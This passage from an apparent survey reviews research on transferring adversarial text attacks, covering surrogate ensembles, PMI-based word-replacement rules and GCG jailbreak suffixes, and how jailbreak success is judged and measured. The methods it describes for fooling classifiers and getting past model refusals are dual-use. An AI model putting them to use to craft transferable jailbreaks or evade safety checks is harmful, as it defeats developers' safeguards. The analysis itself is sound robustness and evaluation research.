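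The paper describes rewrites from BERT-type models as transferring slightly worse than others, but the table barely supports this. Rewrites from BERT-type models fooled LSTMs slightly more often than rewrites from CNNs did. An attacker who didn't know the target's architecture would do best with a BERT-type surrogate, whose transfer rate never fell below 34.6%, whereas the rate for every other surrogate fell below 20% against BERT. Part of this advantage may arise because the rates count only rewrites that fooled the surrogate. BERT is harder to fool, so a rewrite that succeeds has probably changed the text more, which would help it against other models too.

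Two studies of other kinds of attack disagree on how much the surrogate's architecture matters. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) used surrogates to choose which training examples to poison, and found that BERT-type surrogates worked well against other BERT-type models, while LSTM surrogates were generally weaker against them. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) attacked language models that classify network traffic, and got almost the same average success rate from a logistic regression surrogate (50.5%) as from an ensemble of decision trees (50.1%). Unlike prose, though, traffic records have many features that an attacker can adjust numerically.

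### Which differences matter most

Some targets are easier to fool than others, so raw transfer rates don't isolate the effect of a difference between models. Yuan and colleagues therefore trained each target twice from different random starting weights and measured transfer between the two copies. This *base rate* is what an attacker might expect from a surrogate with the same design as the target. They changed one feature of the surrogate at a time and recorded how far transfer fell below the base rate. For example, they tested the effect of architecture for a two-layer LSTM with random word embeddings by using a BiLSTM and a CNN that matched it in everything else.

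| Feature changed | AG News, PWWS | AG News, genetic | Film reviews, PWWS | Film reviews, genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenization | 28.6 | 3.0 | 28.5 | 4.9 |
| Architecture | 19.7 | 1.8 | 14.5 | 2.1 |
| Word embedding | 8.5 | 1.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 |
| Capacity (number of layers) | 6.6 | 1.3 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

The figures are percentage points below the base rate. The effects rank in the same order in all four columns, with tokenization the largest and capacity the smallest. But they are far smaller with the genetic search, and the paper doesn't explain why. With that attack, even the wrong tokenization lowers the rate by less than five points.

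The tokenization figure probably also includes some effect of pretraining, because switching a surrogate from words to a combination of words and characters also means switching to a model that uses ELMo, which is pretrained. The comparison between word-based and character-based models is less affected by this problem. On AG News, rewrites from character-based models fooled word-based ones only 23% to 26% of the time, and transfer in the other direction was at most 22%.

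An example in the paper's appendix suggests one reason. In a headline beginning "Storage, servers bruise HP earnings", Yuan and colleagues replaced "Storage" with each of eight synonyms and measured how far the log-probability of the correct label fell. In one word-based model, "entrepot", "storehouse", "reposition", "warehousing" and "repositing" all lowered it by the same amount, 0.58. This would happen if none of the five were in the model's vocabulary and it treated them all as the same unknown word. Replacing a common word with a rare synonym would then amount to deleting it. A model that works with characters or pieces of words still receives the spelling, so the same substitution may not work on it.

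Embeddings matter less. Rewrites from GloVe models fooled models with random embeddings 48.1% of the time, slightly more often than rewrites from other random-embedding models did (45.7%). Attacks transferred to BERT less often than to models with random embeddings, at average rates of 21.0% and 41.5%. The rates for word2vec (41.3%) and fastText (41.2%) were almost the same as for random embeddings, although Yuan and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes a target more robust even when it covers only the word embeddings.

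### Choosing several surrogates

An attacker who doesn't know the target can attack several surrogates at once, as an *ensemble*. Yuan and colleagues averaged the surrogates' logits, the raw scores that a classifier turns into probabilities, and searched for a rewrite that made the averaged scores favor a wrong label. A word swap that exploits a quirk of one surrogate has little effect on the others' scores, so the search favors swaps that lower the correct label's score in several different models. Those swaps are more likely to affect an unseen model as well.

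With 63 models there are about 68 million possible ensembles of six. To search them, the researchers used a genetic algorithm that scores a set of surrogates $S$ by

$$f(S) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\ \max_{s \in S,\ s \neq t}\ \min_{a \in A}\ r(s,t,a).$$

Here $T$ is the pool of targets, $A$ is the set of attacks, and $r(s,t,a)$ is the share of rewrites made on surrogate $s$ with attack $a$ that fool target $t$. For each target, the inner minimum takes each surrogate's rate under its less successful attack, and the maximum selects the highest of these rates. The sum averages the selected rates over all targets. A set of surrogates scores well if every target has at least one surrogate that works against it.

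The average transfer rates for PWWS on AG News show the effect. GloVe surrogates reach 48.9% against a word2vec model, 21.9% against a character-based model and 17.4% against BERT. Adding fastText surrogates (48.2%, 22.2% and 16.9% against the same targets) barely changes the best rate for any target, and the mean of the three best rates is 29.5%. Adding BERT surrogates instead (34.3%, 32.8% and 39.6%) raises that mean to 40.4%, even though BERT is a weaker surrogate than fastText against word2vec.

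As in the genetic attack on texts, the algorithm builds each new set of models from two parent sets chosen by score. It merges the parents and keeps a random selection of their models, sometimes swapping one for another from the pool. For the PWWS attack on AG News, it produced a six-model ensemble of two ELMo models, three word-based models with different embeddings, and RoBERTa.

The algorithm's ensembles usually transferred better than those a senior researcher chose, especially when the ensembles were small. For a two-model ensemble, the researcher chose a word-based LSTM and a character-based CNN, while the algorithm chose an ELMo LSTM and a GloVe CNN for PWWS attacks on AG News. Some ensembles exceeded the average base rate, so an attacker with several different surrogates can do better than one with a single surrogate of the same design as the target. The gains from adding models shrank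 after six.

One weakness of the score is that it uses the transfer rates of single surrogates without any test of the ensemble. It also needs transfer rates against the models in $T$, the same pool on which the researchers reported their results. A real attacker can measure transfer only among models they already have and must hope that the target resembles one of them.

### Word-replacement rules and bias in the training data

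Yuan and colleagues next condensed the ensemble attack into fixed rules, such as "in a positive review, replace 'brilliant' with 'brainy'". They tried every allowed substitution in every training text and averaged its effect on the ensemble. If $g_z(x)$ is the ensemble's logit for label $z$, replacing $w$ with $\hat{w}$ in a text $x$ with correct label $y$ to get $\hat{x}$ contributes

$$\big[g_y(x) - g_y(\hat{x})\big] + \sum_{z \neq y}\big[g_z(\hat{x}) - g_z(x)\big].$$

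A substitution rule gets a high score when it lowers the logit of the correct label and raises those of the other labels. The attacker applies the highest-scoring rules that fit a new text, changing up to 30% of its words, without querying any model.

On AG News, the rules fooled the 63 models 69.0% of the time on average. PWWS, run directly on each model with about 176 queries per text, succeeded 69.1% of the time, and the genetic search succeeded 82.4% of the time with about 381 queries. BERT was harder to fool, with success rates of 33.0% for the rules and 65.5% for the genetic search. The 63 models include the six in the ensemble, which slightly raises the rules' average. But the approach also worked on three textual entailment models not used to find the rules, succeeding 68.4% to 73.8% of the time, close to TextFooler's rates with about 24 queries per text.

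The researchers then built a second set of rules without using any model. They counted how often each word occurs with each label in the training data and calculated

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,z) = \frac{p(w,z)}{p(w)\,p(z)},$$

which compares how often word $w$ and label $z$ occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. (PMI stands for pointwise mutual information, which normally includes a logarithm.) The new rules replace a word associated with the correct label by a synonym associated with another label. They fooled the 63 models 39.6% of the time on AG News and 79.0% on film reviews, where the rules from the ensemble reached 87.7%.

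On film reviews, simple word counts are enough to achieve most of the attack's success. In that dataset, "toilet" goes with negative reviews and "bathroom" with positive ones, while "web" goes with positive reviews and "network" with negative ones. None of these words expresses an opinion. The associations are accidents of the sample, but any classifier trained on it can learn them, and an attacker with the same or similar data can find them. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) notes that attackers without a surrogate can train one on outside data, which may contain some of the same associations.

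Some rules don't expose a bias. Replacing "average" with "mediocre", for example, makes a criticism harsher, so a classifier that responds to the difference has learned something real about English. The direction of the published PMI values is probably more reliable than their size, because they run up to 6.478 although the printed formula can't exceed 2 when half of the reviews are positive.

Yuan and colleagues avoided BERT-ATTACK and BAE because neither guarantees that replacement words are synonyms, but WordNet's replacements can also change the meaning. One news item that fooled all 63 models refers to "Chairman Bush" instead of "President Bush", and another renames the company Nortel Networks "Nortel Web". The paper reports no human ratings of the rewrites.

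### From an LSTM to BERT

In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) tested transfer with a single phrase, or *trigger*, that an attacker puts in front of any text. To keep the phrase fluent, they used a generator that turns a random vector into words. They adjusted the vector along the gradient of the classifier's loss, kept it close to its starting point, and repeated the process from 256 starting points. They then chose a trigger by balancing its effect on the classifier against its fluency.

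The surrogate was a two-layer LSTM trained on film-review sentences. Triggers prepared on it cut BERT's accuracy on positive sentences by 13.91 percentage points, from 92.86% to about 79%, and on negative sentences by 51.19 points, from 91.15% to about 40%. In reverse, triggers prepared on BERT cut the LSTM's accuracy by 41.26 points on positive sentences and 25.33 on negative ones, so neither model was consistently the better surrogate.

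An LSTM processes a sentence word by word, while BERT relates all the words to one another at once, and the two models also tokenize text differently. The triggers transferred despite these differences, so they exploited at least some features common to both models. They also lowered the performance of an LSTM trained on a different set of film reviews by 18 to 29 points, so quirks of one training set probably don't explain the whole effect.

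These drops aren't comparable with Yuan and colleagues' 19.0% transfer rate from LSTMs to BERT. Song and colleagues looked for one phrase that works on many sentences, which discourages reliance on the details of any one sentence. A trigger also adds content. One of their triggers for positive sentences was "the accident forced the empty windows shut down". It contains no word from the sentiment list that the search excluded, but it describes an accident, so a classifier that becomes less favourable may be responding to the phrase's negative meaning. Human raters called 44% of the attack texts natural, compared with 83% of real ones, but they didn't check whether the trigger had changed the correct label.

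### Disagreement over which words matter

*TF-Attack* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found much weaker transfer from BERT-ATTACK. On IMDB film reviews, BERT-ATTACK's rewrites fooled the surrogate they were made to fool 86% to 95% of the time, but other models only 9% to 27%. The models ranged from a small CNN to the language models LLaMA and Baichuan, with ChatGPT as an additional target.

Their explanation is that different words matter for different models. BERT-ATTACK ranks words much as TextFooler does, but masks each word instead of deleting it. For one sentence that Li and colleagues plotted, BERT gave a few words high scores, while LLaMA's scores were almost the same for every word. A CNN and an LSTM also ranked a sentence's words differently.

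The film review from the TextFooler example, "A wonderful cast and a moving ending rescue a slight plot", shows how this could stop a rewrite from transferring. The surrogate below is the classifier invented for that example, and the target is also invented. Each score is the drop in the probability of "positive" when that word is deleted.

| Word | Fall on the surrogate | Rank | Fall on the target | Rank |
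|---|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 0.45 | 1 | 0.05 | 4 |
| moving | 0.19 | 2 | 0.07 | 3 |
| rescue | 0.11 | 3 | 0.16 | 1 |
| cast | 0.04 | 4 | 0.09 | 2 |

As before, the attack stops after replacing "wonderful" and "moving", because the surrogate's probability of "positive" has by then fallen to 0.47. Of the four words, these two affect the target's prediction least, and "rescue", which the attack doesn't replace, affects it most. The target's probability of "positive" might fall from 0.94 to 0.88, which leaves the label unchanged.

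The rewrite has overfitted the surrogate, much as a model can overfit its training data and do badly on new data. The attack used the surrogate's ranking to choose which words to replace and its scores to choose the synonyms, and it stopped as soon as the surrogate's label changed. At 0.47, the rewrite is barely past that point, so a slightly different model could easily still classify it correctly.

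TF-Attack uses ChatGPT instead of the surrogate to sort the words into five levels of importance. It also adds random noise when deciding whether a replacement has worked, so that the search depends less on the surrogate's exact scores. Its success rate on models other than the surrogate was 15 to 59 percentage points higher than BERT-ATTACK's.

However, TF-Attack also adds typos, punctuation, paraphrases and random user names. One of its rewrites contains "crekation" for "creation" and ends with "@kjdjq2". Any of these additions could account for some of the gain, and Li and colleagues didn't test how much transfer improves when only the ranking changes. They did compare rankings in a direct attack on LLaMA, where switching BERT-ATTACK to the five levels raised its success rate from 84.2% to 86.9%. People also found the rewrites harder to classify, correctly labeling 79% of altered IMDB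 reviews and 88% of originals.

Yuan and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion from a headline about HP. Most of their models relied mainly on the words "Storage", "servers" and "HP", and the researchers attributed transfer between these models to this agreement. BERT-type and character-based models weighted the words differently, which is consistent with their lower transfer rates. The two accounts are compatible if agreement helps transfer and disagreement prevents it, but both papers illustrate the point with very few sentences. Neither paper reports a proper test, which would measure how closely pairs of models agree over many texts and check whether pairs that agree more have higher transfer rates.

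### Diverse weightings of the surrogates

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) also use an ensemble of surrogates in *SEP-Attack*, but they argue against giving every surrogate equal weight. The best weights depend on the target, which the attacker can't query while preparing the text, so SEP-Attack prepares rewrites under several weightings. It chooses these with a *determinantal point process*, which favours sets whose members differ from one another.

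Suppose there are two surrogates and three possible weightings, $a = (0.9, 0.1)$, $b = (0.8, 0.2)$ and $c = (0.1, 0.9)$. Both $a$ and $b$ rely mostly on the first surrogate, so using both adds little. A determinantal point process scores a pair by the determinant of its table of dot products:

$$\det\begin{pmatrix} a\cdot a & a\cdot b \\ a\cdot b & b\cdot b\end{pmatrix} = (a\cdot a)(b\cdot b) - (a\cdot b)^2.$$

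This equals the squared area of the parallelogram with sides $a$ and $b$. If the vectors point in nearly the same direction, the parallelogram is thin and the determinant is close to zero. Here the pair $a, b$ scores 0.01 and the pair $a, c$ scores 0.64, so the process is 64 times as likely to choose the second pair. For larger sets, the determinant is a squared volume, and it is zero if any weighting is a linear combination of the others.

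Liu and colleagues generate random weightings and put their dot products in a matrix $\mathcal{K}$. They give a set $\mathcal{E}$ of weightings the probability $\det(\mathcal{K}_{\mathcal{E}})/\det(\mathcal{K})$, where $\mathcal{K}_{\mathcal{E}}$ is the part of the matrix for that set. The denominator as printed is zero whenever there are more weightings than surrogates, but this doesn't affect which set is best, since the denominator would be the same for every set of a given size.

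With four surrogates and four weightings, the attack then proceeds as follows.

1. For each weighting, it scores a text by the surrogates' weighted average margin, meaning the probability of the correct label minus that of the strongest wrong label.
2. It replaces words with the synonyms that lower this score most, and deliberately goes past the limit on how much of the text may change.
3. It restores original words one at a time, choosing those whose return does least to help the surrogates, until the text is back within the limit. This corrects some mistakes in the original ranking of words.
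4. Ten rounds for each weighting give 40 candidates. The attack makes small further synonym changes to each one and keeps the ten candidates that, after these changes, still do best against the surrogates with equal weights.

The determinantal point process therefore diversifies the candidates only indirectly, by diversifying the weightings. The last step is meant to avoid overfitting, since a rewrite that stops working after one more synonym swap probably depends on a quirk of the surrogates.

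### SEP-Attack's results and baselines

The attack sends ten candidates to the target and succeeds if any of them works. The table gives success rates against BERT, with RoBERTa, ALBERT, an LSTM and a CNN as surrogates. The two transfer baselines also had ten tries. One applies Yuan and colleagues' rules, and the other runs TextFooler on an ensemble. The last column gives the best result from six query-based attacks with 100 queries.

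| Dataset | SEP-Attack | Replacement rules | TextFooler on an ensemble | Best query-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 70.2% | 38.0% | 19.1% | 63.1% |
| AG News | 58.8% | 22.4% | 12.7% | 40.5% |
| Yelp | 93.0% | 42.7% | 27.5% | 45.9% |
| IMDB | 99.1% | 25.9% | 37.4% | 45.4% |

On 100 Yelp reviews, SEP-Attack succeeded 64.1% of the time against Alibaba Cloud's commercial sentiment service and 75.3% against Google Cloud's. Liu and colleagues also tested the attack on three language models used as classifiers. On Yelp, it succeeded 65.0% of the time against Llama-3-8B, 72.9% against Mistral-7B and 64.4% against GPT-3.5. On AG News, the rates were 32% to 42%. These models are small or old by 2026 standards, and they were only labeling texts, so the results don't measure refusals.

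SEP-Attack clearly beats both transfer baselines under these conditions, but the comparison with query-based attacks is less fair than it looks. An average IMDB review has 215 words, so TextFooler would usually use up its 100 queries ranking words before it tried any replacements. Its 7.1% success rate against BERT on IMDB mostly reflects that limit. SEP-Attack also isn't a pure transfer attack, because it gets ten tries at the target.

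SEP-Attack's baselines don't include TF-Attack, although it appeared two years earlier and has the same aim. It is unclear how much the determinantal point process contributes. With purely random weightings, SEP-Attack fooled BERT 57.3% of the time on AG News, only 1.5 points below the full method. On Yelp, random weightings gave 89.7%. The paper reports the full method's Yelp rate as 99.1% in this comparison but 93.0% everywhere else, so the gain over random weightings is either about nine points or about three. If 93.0% is correct, dropping the final selection step lowered the success rate by less than half a point on both datasets. Most of SEP-Attack's advantage over earlier methods must therefore come from other parts of the method, perhaps from replacing too many words and then restoring some, or from having ten different candidates to try.

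Liu and colleagues report no human evaluation, and their examples suggest that many of the successful attacks would fail one. In an IMDB review, the attack changed "an engaging story" to "an implicate story" and "good performances" to "adequate performances", which is weaker praise.

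## How transfer to an aligned model is measured

To measure whether an attack transfers to a chatbot, someone has to decide whether the chatbot's response gives the attacker what the request asked for. A response that isn't a refusal can still be vague, wrong or off topic. Counting a classifier's errors is easier, because the classifier outputs one label from a short list and the experimenter knows the correct one.

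Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce an attack that translated harmful requests into Scots Gaelic and had reportedly succeeded in 43% of attempts against GPT-4. The partial response shown in the published example looked like a real answer, but the full responses that Souly and colleagues got were mostly empty or incoherent.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the true criterion for success, such as an expert's ruling on whether a response breaks a policy, from the *judge*, the person or program that stands in for it. An attack success rate (ASR) is calculated from the judge's verdicts, but conclusions about safety depend on whether attacks meet the true criterion.

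### Success with and without the perturbation

If an aligned model answers 8 of 100 harmful requests as written and 40 with a perturbation, the attack success rate (ASR) is 40% and the increase over the unperturbed requests (ΔASR) is 32 percentage points. Neither figure shows which requests changed. The model answers 32 requests it previously refused if it still answers the original eight, or 40 if it now refuses all eight.

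*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) reports the change in attack success rate (ΔASR) but sets negative values to zero, which can make a useless perturbation look slightly effective. If chance alone produces changes of −4, 0 and +4 points in three runs, the average is zero, but setting the −4 to zero raises it to about 1.3.

Their main tests used 25 requests, so a single response changes the success rate by four percentage points. Souly and colleagues calculate the worst-case margin of error for a success rate, at 90% confidence, as $1.64\sqrt{0.25/n}$. This gives about 5 points for the 313 requests in their own benchmark and 16 points for 25 requests.

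The choice of requests also affects the baseline. Souly and colleagues found that earlier datasets include requests GPT-4 readily answers without any attack, so they kept only requests that the major developers' latest models refused.

### Two transfer rates

The *conditional transfer rate* counts only texts that worked on the surrogate, as Yuan and colleagues did with classifiers. If 60 of 100 texts work on the surrogate and 18 of those also work on the target, the conditional rate is 30%. The rate over all 100 texts includes those that failed on the surrogate. If four of those work on the target, the overall rate is 22%. The conditional rate is the relevant one for an attacker who discards texts that fail on the surrogate.

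A transfer rate conditional on success against the surrogate needs its own baseline, because the texts that work on the surrogate may contain milder requests that the target would have answered anyway. If the conditional rate is 30% and the target answers six of the 60 underlying requests as originally written, the perturbation adds 20 percentage points.

*AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026) took 15 prompts that had made a small Llama model fail at ordinary tasks, such as keeping to a length limit, and tested them on a larger one. It reports that a substantial fraction transferred, based on a preliminary manual review, but gives neither a transfer rate nor the larger model's results on the original prompts. A conditional test like this one reveals little without those figures. At least one original prompt already contained conflicting instructions, so the larger model might have failed it without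 any perturbation.

### One response or the best of ten

Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same text can get a refusal on one attempt and an answer on the next. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, collect ten responses to each text and have a judge give each one a score $r_j$ between 0 and 1. They define *strength* as the mean score and *success* as the maximum:

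$$\mu = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} r_j, \qquad \delta = \max_j r_j.$$

If one of ten responses scores 0.9 and the other nine score 0, strength is 0.09 and success is 0.9. The text rarely works, but an attacker who can try ten times may need only one good answer.

Angell and colleagues measure transfer by selecting texts whose strength on the surrogate reaches a threshold and averaging those texts' success on the target. They vary the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, so the measure covers only texts that are strong on the surrogate, and a text of strength 0.09 would never qualify. Because the measure is an average, a value of 0.6 could mean that most texts work fully or that all of them work partly.

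Success rates based on different numbers of attempts aren't comparable. A text that works on 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues liken such comparisons to a medical trial that measures two-year survival under one treatment and three-year survival under another. More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses has a 40% chance of flagging at least one of ten harmless responses.

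### Refusal phrases, safety classifiers and StrongREJECT

The simplest judge searches a response for refusal phrases and counts it as a success if it finds none. The list that Meade and colleagues reproduce from earlier work includes "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", but also "Hello!" and "illegal". This judge would therefore mistake an answer that mentions in passing that something is illegal for a refusal, and rambling that contains none of the phrases for a jailbreak. Meade and colleagues call this method brittle and mainly use Llama-Guard, a safety classifier that labels responses as harmful or harmless.

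Safety classifiers have a different weakness. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) points out that a response can be toxic without answering the request, and that a harmful answer can use neutral language.

StrongREJECT, the judge that Souly and colleagues developed, has a language model decide whether the response is a refusal and rate how specific and convincing it is. The score is

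$$(1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2},$$

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the two ratings, originally from 1 to 5, are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A response that isn't a refusal and gets 4 for specificity and 2 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.25)/2 = 0.5.

Souly and colleagues compared judges' scores with human ratings on 1,361 responses from four models under 17 attacks, taking the median of five people's ratings as the correct score. In the table, bias is the judge's average score minus the human average. The last column shows how closely the judge's ranking of the attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the human ranking, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

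| Judge | Bias | Mean absolute error | Error where people scored above 0 | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 0.484 | 0.580 | 0.372 | −0.394 |
| OpenAI moderation API | −0.161 | 0.197 | 0.761 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.013 | 0.090 | 0.239 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT | 0.012 | 0.077 | 0.196 | 0.846 |

Refusal matching greatly overstated success and tended to rank the attacks in the wrong order. The moderation API, a general safety classifier, had a tolerable average error but missed most of the harmful content. The published errors imply that people gave about three quarters of the responses a score of zero, so a classifier that rarely flags anything will often be right. HarmBench is also a classifier, but its developers trained it to decide whether a response carries out a specified harmful behaviour, and it did almost as well as StrongREJECT. The judge's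 task seems to matter more than whether the judge is a classifier or a prompted language model.

Mu's later comparison of six judges supports this ranking. On 400 human-labelled responses, StrongREJECT was right 89.5% of the time and HarmBench 88.3%. JADES, a newer judge that splits each request into smaller questions and scores the answers, reached 92.3%. Its developers also built that dataset, but JADES came first on another group's dataset too.

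### How judge errors distort the rates

The second dataset contains 330 responses, none of them outright refusals, and people labelled 73 as successful jailbreaks. JailbreakBench's judge, which gives a single overall verdict, was right 85.5% of the time, but calling every response a failure would have been right 78% of the time. Mu's figures imply that the judge flagged about 85 responses, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 real successes.

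These errors largely cancel in the overall success rate, which would be 26% by the judge's labels and 22% by human labels. But a conditional transfer test requires knowing which texts worked on the surrogate, and about a third of the texts selected as successes would actually be failures.

Judge errors can also shrink ΔASR. If a judge detects a share $r$ of real successes and wrongly flags a share $f$ of failures, a true success rate $p$ produces a measured rate of $rp + f(1-p)$. When $r$ and $f$ are the same with and without the perturbation,

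$$\Delta\text{ASR}_{\text{measured}} = (r - f)\,\Delta\text{ASR}_{\text{true}}.$$

For JailbreakBench's judge on this dataset, $r$ is about 0.75 and $f$ about 0.12, so a true rise of 32 points would be measured as about 20. In practice, $f$ is probably lower without the perturbation, because most responses are then plain refusals, which are easy to judge. This raises the measured ΔASR, possibly above the true value.

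*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four judges on responses from attacked models, using 6,642 human labels. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges' average accuracy was below 60%, where guessing would give 50%. However, people labelled only responses that a version of StrongREJECT had flagged. This left out the obvious refusals, so the result shows only that judges struggle with doubtful cases.

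The same selection suggests that StrongREJECT can do much worse than its own validation implies. By the paper's counts, people rated only 1,437 (22%) of the flagged responses as harmful. (The paper prints 78% beside that count, but also says that the number of responses falls as the harm rating rises, which fits 22%.) Some attacks sampled many responses per request, up to 10,000 in one case, so even a good judge's rare mistakes would accumulate.

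*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for false successes by multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are really harmful. In one comparison on a small Gemma model, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after this correction. But the correction doesn't account for successes that the judge misses. Applied to JailbreakBench's judge on Mu's second dataset, it would lower the ASR from 26% to 17%, well below the 22% based on human labels. Dividing by $r$ as well would fix this, but estimating $r$ requires human labels for responses that the judge didn't flag.

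Using several judges doesn't necessarily help, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* found behaviours on which the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. Judges can also agree often merely because one verdict is very common. Two of Khandelwal's judges agreed 87% of the time, but both called almost every response a failure, so they would have agreed about that often by chance.

### The jailbreak tax

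StrongREJECT rewards an answer for being specific and convincing, and a wrong answer can be both. Checking whether harmful answers are correct takes expertise, so Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, made models refuse questions whose answers are easy to check. They used instructions or extra training to make Llama models refuse mathematics or biology questions, applied eight kinds of jailbreak, and marked the answers. They define the tax as

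$$\text{JTax} = \frac{\text{BaseUtil} - \text{JailUtil}}{\text{BaseUtil}},$$

where BaseUtil is the model's accuracy before it learned to refuse and JailUtil is its accuracy on the questions it answers under the jailbreak. Leaving refusals out of JailUtil separates the quality of the answers from the jailbreak's success rate.

The largest loss of accuracy was 92%. In another test, Llama 3.1 70B normally got 93.9% of school mathematics problems right. An attack called PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the prompt, cut that accuracy by 91%, to about 8%. Cancelling the instruction to refuse did not reduce accuracy, so the instruction itself hadn't damaged the model. Rewriting can also lose part of a question, just as paraphrasing a film review can lose part of its meaning. Nikolić and colleagues told the rewriting model to change only the surrounding text, but some of the loss may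 still come from altered questions.

The tax had no clear relation to the success rate, so a high ASR doesn't show that the answers are good. The tax also wasn't consistently lower for larger Llama models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that it was lower for more capable models among Anthropic's Claude models. Across 28 jailbreaks, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at its highest thinking setting. Most of these jailbreaks used ciphers, some of which the weaker models couldn't decode, so the gap between models may be smaller for attacks that reword the request. For each jailbreak, Zhu and colleagues also kept the best result from ten prompting strategies, which lowers the measured tax.

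If the tax falls with capability, a weak surrogate's answers will understate the quality of a stronger target's. An attacker could then discard a text that scored badly because the surrogate answered poorly, even though it might have worked on the target.

### Commercial APIs

A commercial API gives access to a service that includes more than the model. The provider may add a hidden system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's text), screen the input, or check the output. If a transferred text fails, the model may have refused it, or a filter may have blocked it before it reached the model. Success is also ambiguous, because the same text might have failed under a different system prompt.

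Providers can change any part of the service without notice. Meade and colleagues give little weight to their results on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 because OpenAI might already have patched the models against the suffixes they were testing. Rerunning the unperturbed requests at the same time gives a fair baseline for ΔASR, but it doesn't show which part of the service blocked the perturbed ones.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* left out proprietary models, partly because of such updates and partly because sending harmful requests often got accounts suspended. Updates also affect judges that run on commercial APIs. If the target and the judge are both hosted, an update to either one can change the success rate between two runs of the same texts. Angell and colleagues note that even without an update, GPT-4 can give different responses to the same prompt at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove randomness.

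## Results on aligned language models

Aligned models also do ordinary jobs such as labelling reviews, and an attacker can disrupt those with the same word swaps that fool BERT. *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a broad test of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, tested this with AdvGLUE++, a set of texts produced by word-level attacks on open chatbots such as Alpaca and Vicuna, which are small models fine-tuned from Meta's LLaMA. Both OpenAI models got many of the transferred texts wrong. Some of those errors may come from flawed texts, since annotators checking the original Adversarial GLUE rejected more than half of the word-level rewrites they saw.

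GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now old models. The closest follow-up is SEP-Attack's 2026 test on language models used as classifiers, but its targets are barely newer. In both tests the attacker only needs the model to make a mistake, whereas getting past a refusal requires the model to understand the request and answer it anyway.

### The claim of universal transfer

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) introduced the idea that one text could make almost any chatbot comply with harmful requests. Its attack, GCG, searches on open models for a single suffix that makes an agreeable reply more likely across many such requests. Suffixes found using the open chatbots Vicuna and Guanaco also worked on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models. Because the suffixes were mostly gibberish, a natural conclusion was that they exploited something common to all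 aligned models.

Meade and colleagues tested transfer on 13 open models. They used three of the original surrogate combinations (Vicuna-7B alone, two sizes of Vicuna, and two sizes each of Vicuna and Guanaco) and prepared three suffixes on each. Transfer was inconsistent. Two of the three combinations produced some transfer to MPT-7B-Chat, and the two Vicuna-only combinations produced some transfer to Guanaco-7B. OpenChat-3.5-7B largely resisted the suffixes. On Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β, the mean ΔASR was zero.

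Meade and colleagues set negative values to zero before averaging, so a fall in one run couldn't cancel a rise in another, and the mean of zero shows that no suffix produced a net increase. The test also favoured the attacker, because it used the same 25 requests on which the suffixes had been prepared. But 25 requests are too few to rule out a small effect.

Meade and colleagues reproduced some of Zou and colleagues' results, including transfer to GPT-3.5, though they saw little transfer to GPT-4. They don't say the original results were wrong, and differences between the studies could have affected the results. Meade and colleagues chose more varied requests, replaced the search for refusal phrases with a safety classifier, and added open target models whose developers had trained them more thoroughly for safety. Despite the title *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, they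 argue only that GCG doesn't reliably find suffixes that work on most other models, and they leave open whether such suffixes exist.

### Preference optimisation and fine-tuning alone

The three models with a mean of zero were all trained with *preference optimisation*, which uses comparisons between responses to train a model to produce the kind people prefer. The main methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). Supervised fine-tuning, a simpler method, trains a model to imitate example responses. Meade and colleagues group their models by whether training included preference optimisation for safety, and argue that this explains much of the difference in transfer.

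The first experiment tested whether the robust models would make better surrogates. It used six such models, singly and in three pairs, with three suffixes prepared on each of the nine surrogates. None of the surrogates produced suffixes that transferred consistently, and no suffix worked on either size of Llama 2 unless it had been prepared on Llama 2. Suffixes didn't transfer between Llama2-7B-Chat and Llama2-13B-Chat either, even though the two models share a developer, a tokenizer and most of their design.

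But many of these suffixes had barely worked on their own surrogates. On Llama2-13B-Chat the average ΔASR was 4.0 points, or one request in 25, and two of the three suffixes prepared on both Llama 2 models together got no harmful responses from either. These results show that the attack worked poorly on robust models, but they provide little evidence about how often a suffix that works on its surrogate would also work on other models.

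The fine-tuned models were easier to attack. Suffixes for them took fewer steps to find, worked more often, and transferred more easily from other surrogates. Most suffixes found on these models also worked on new requests from five safety benchmarks.

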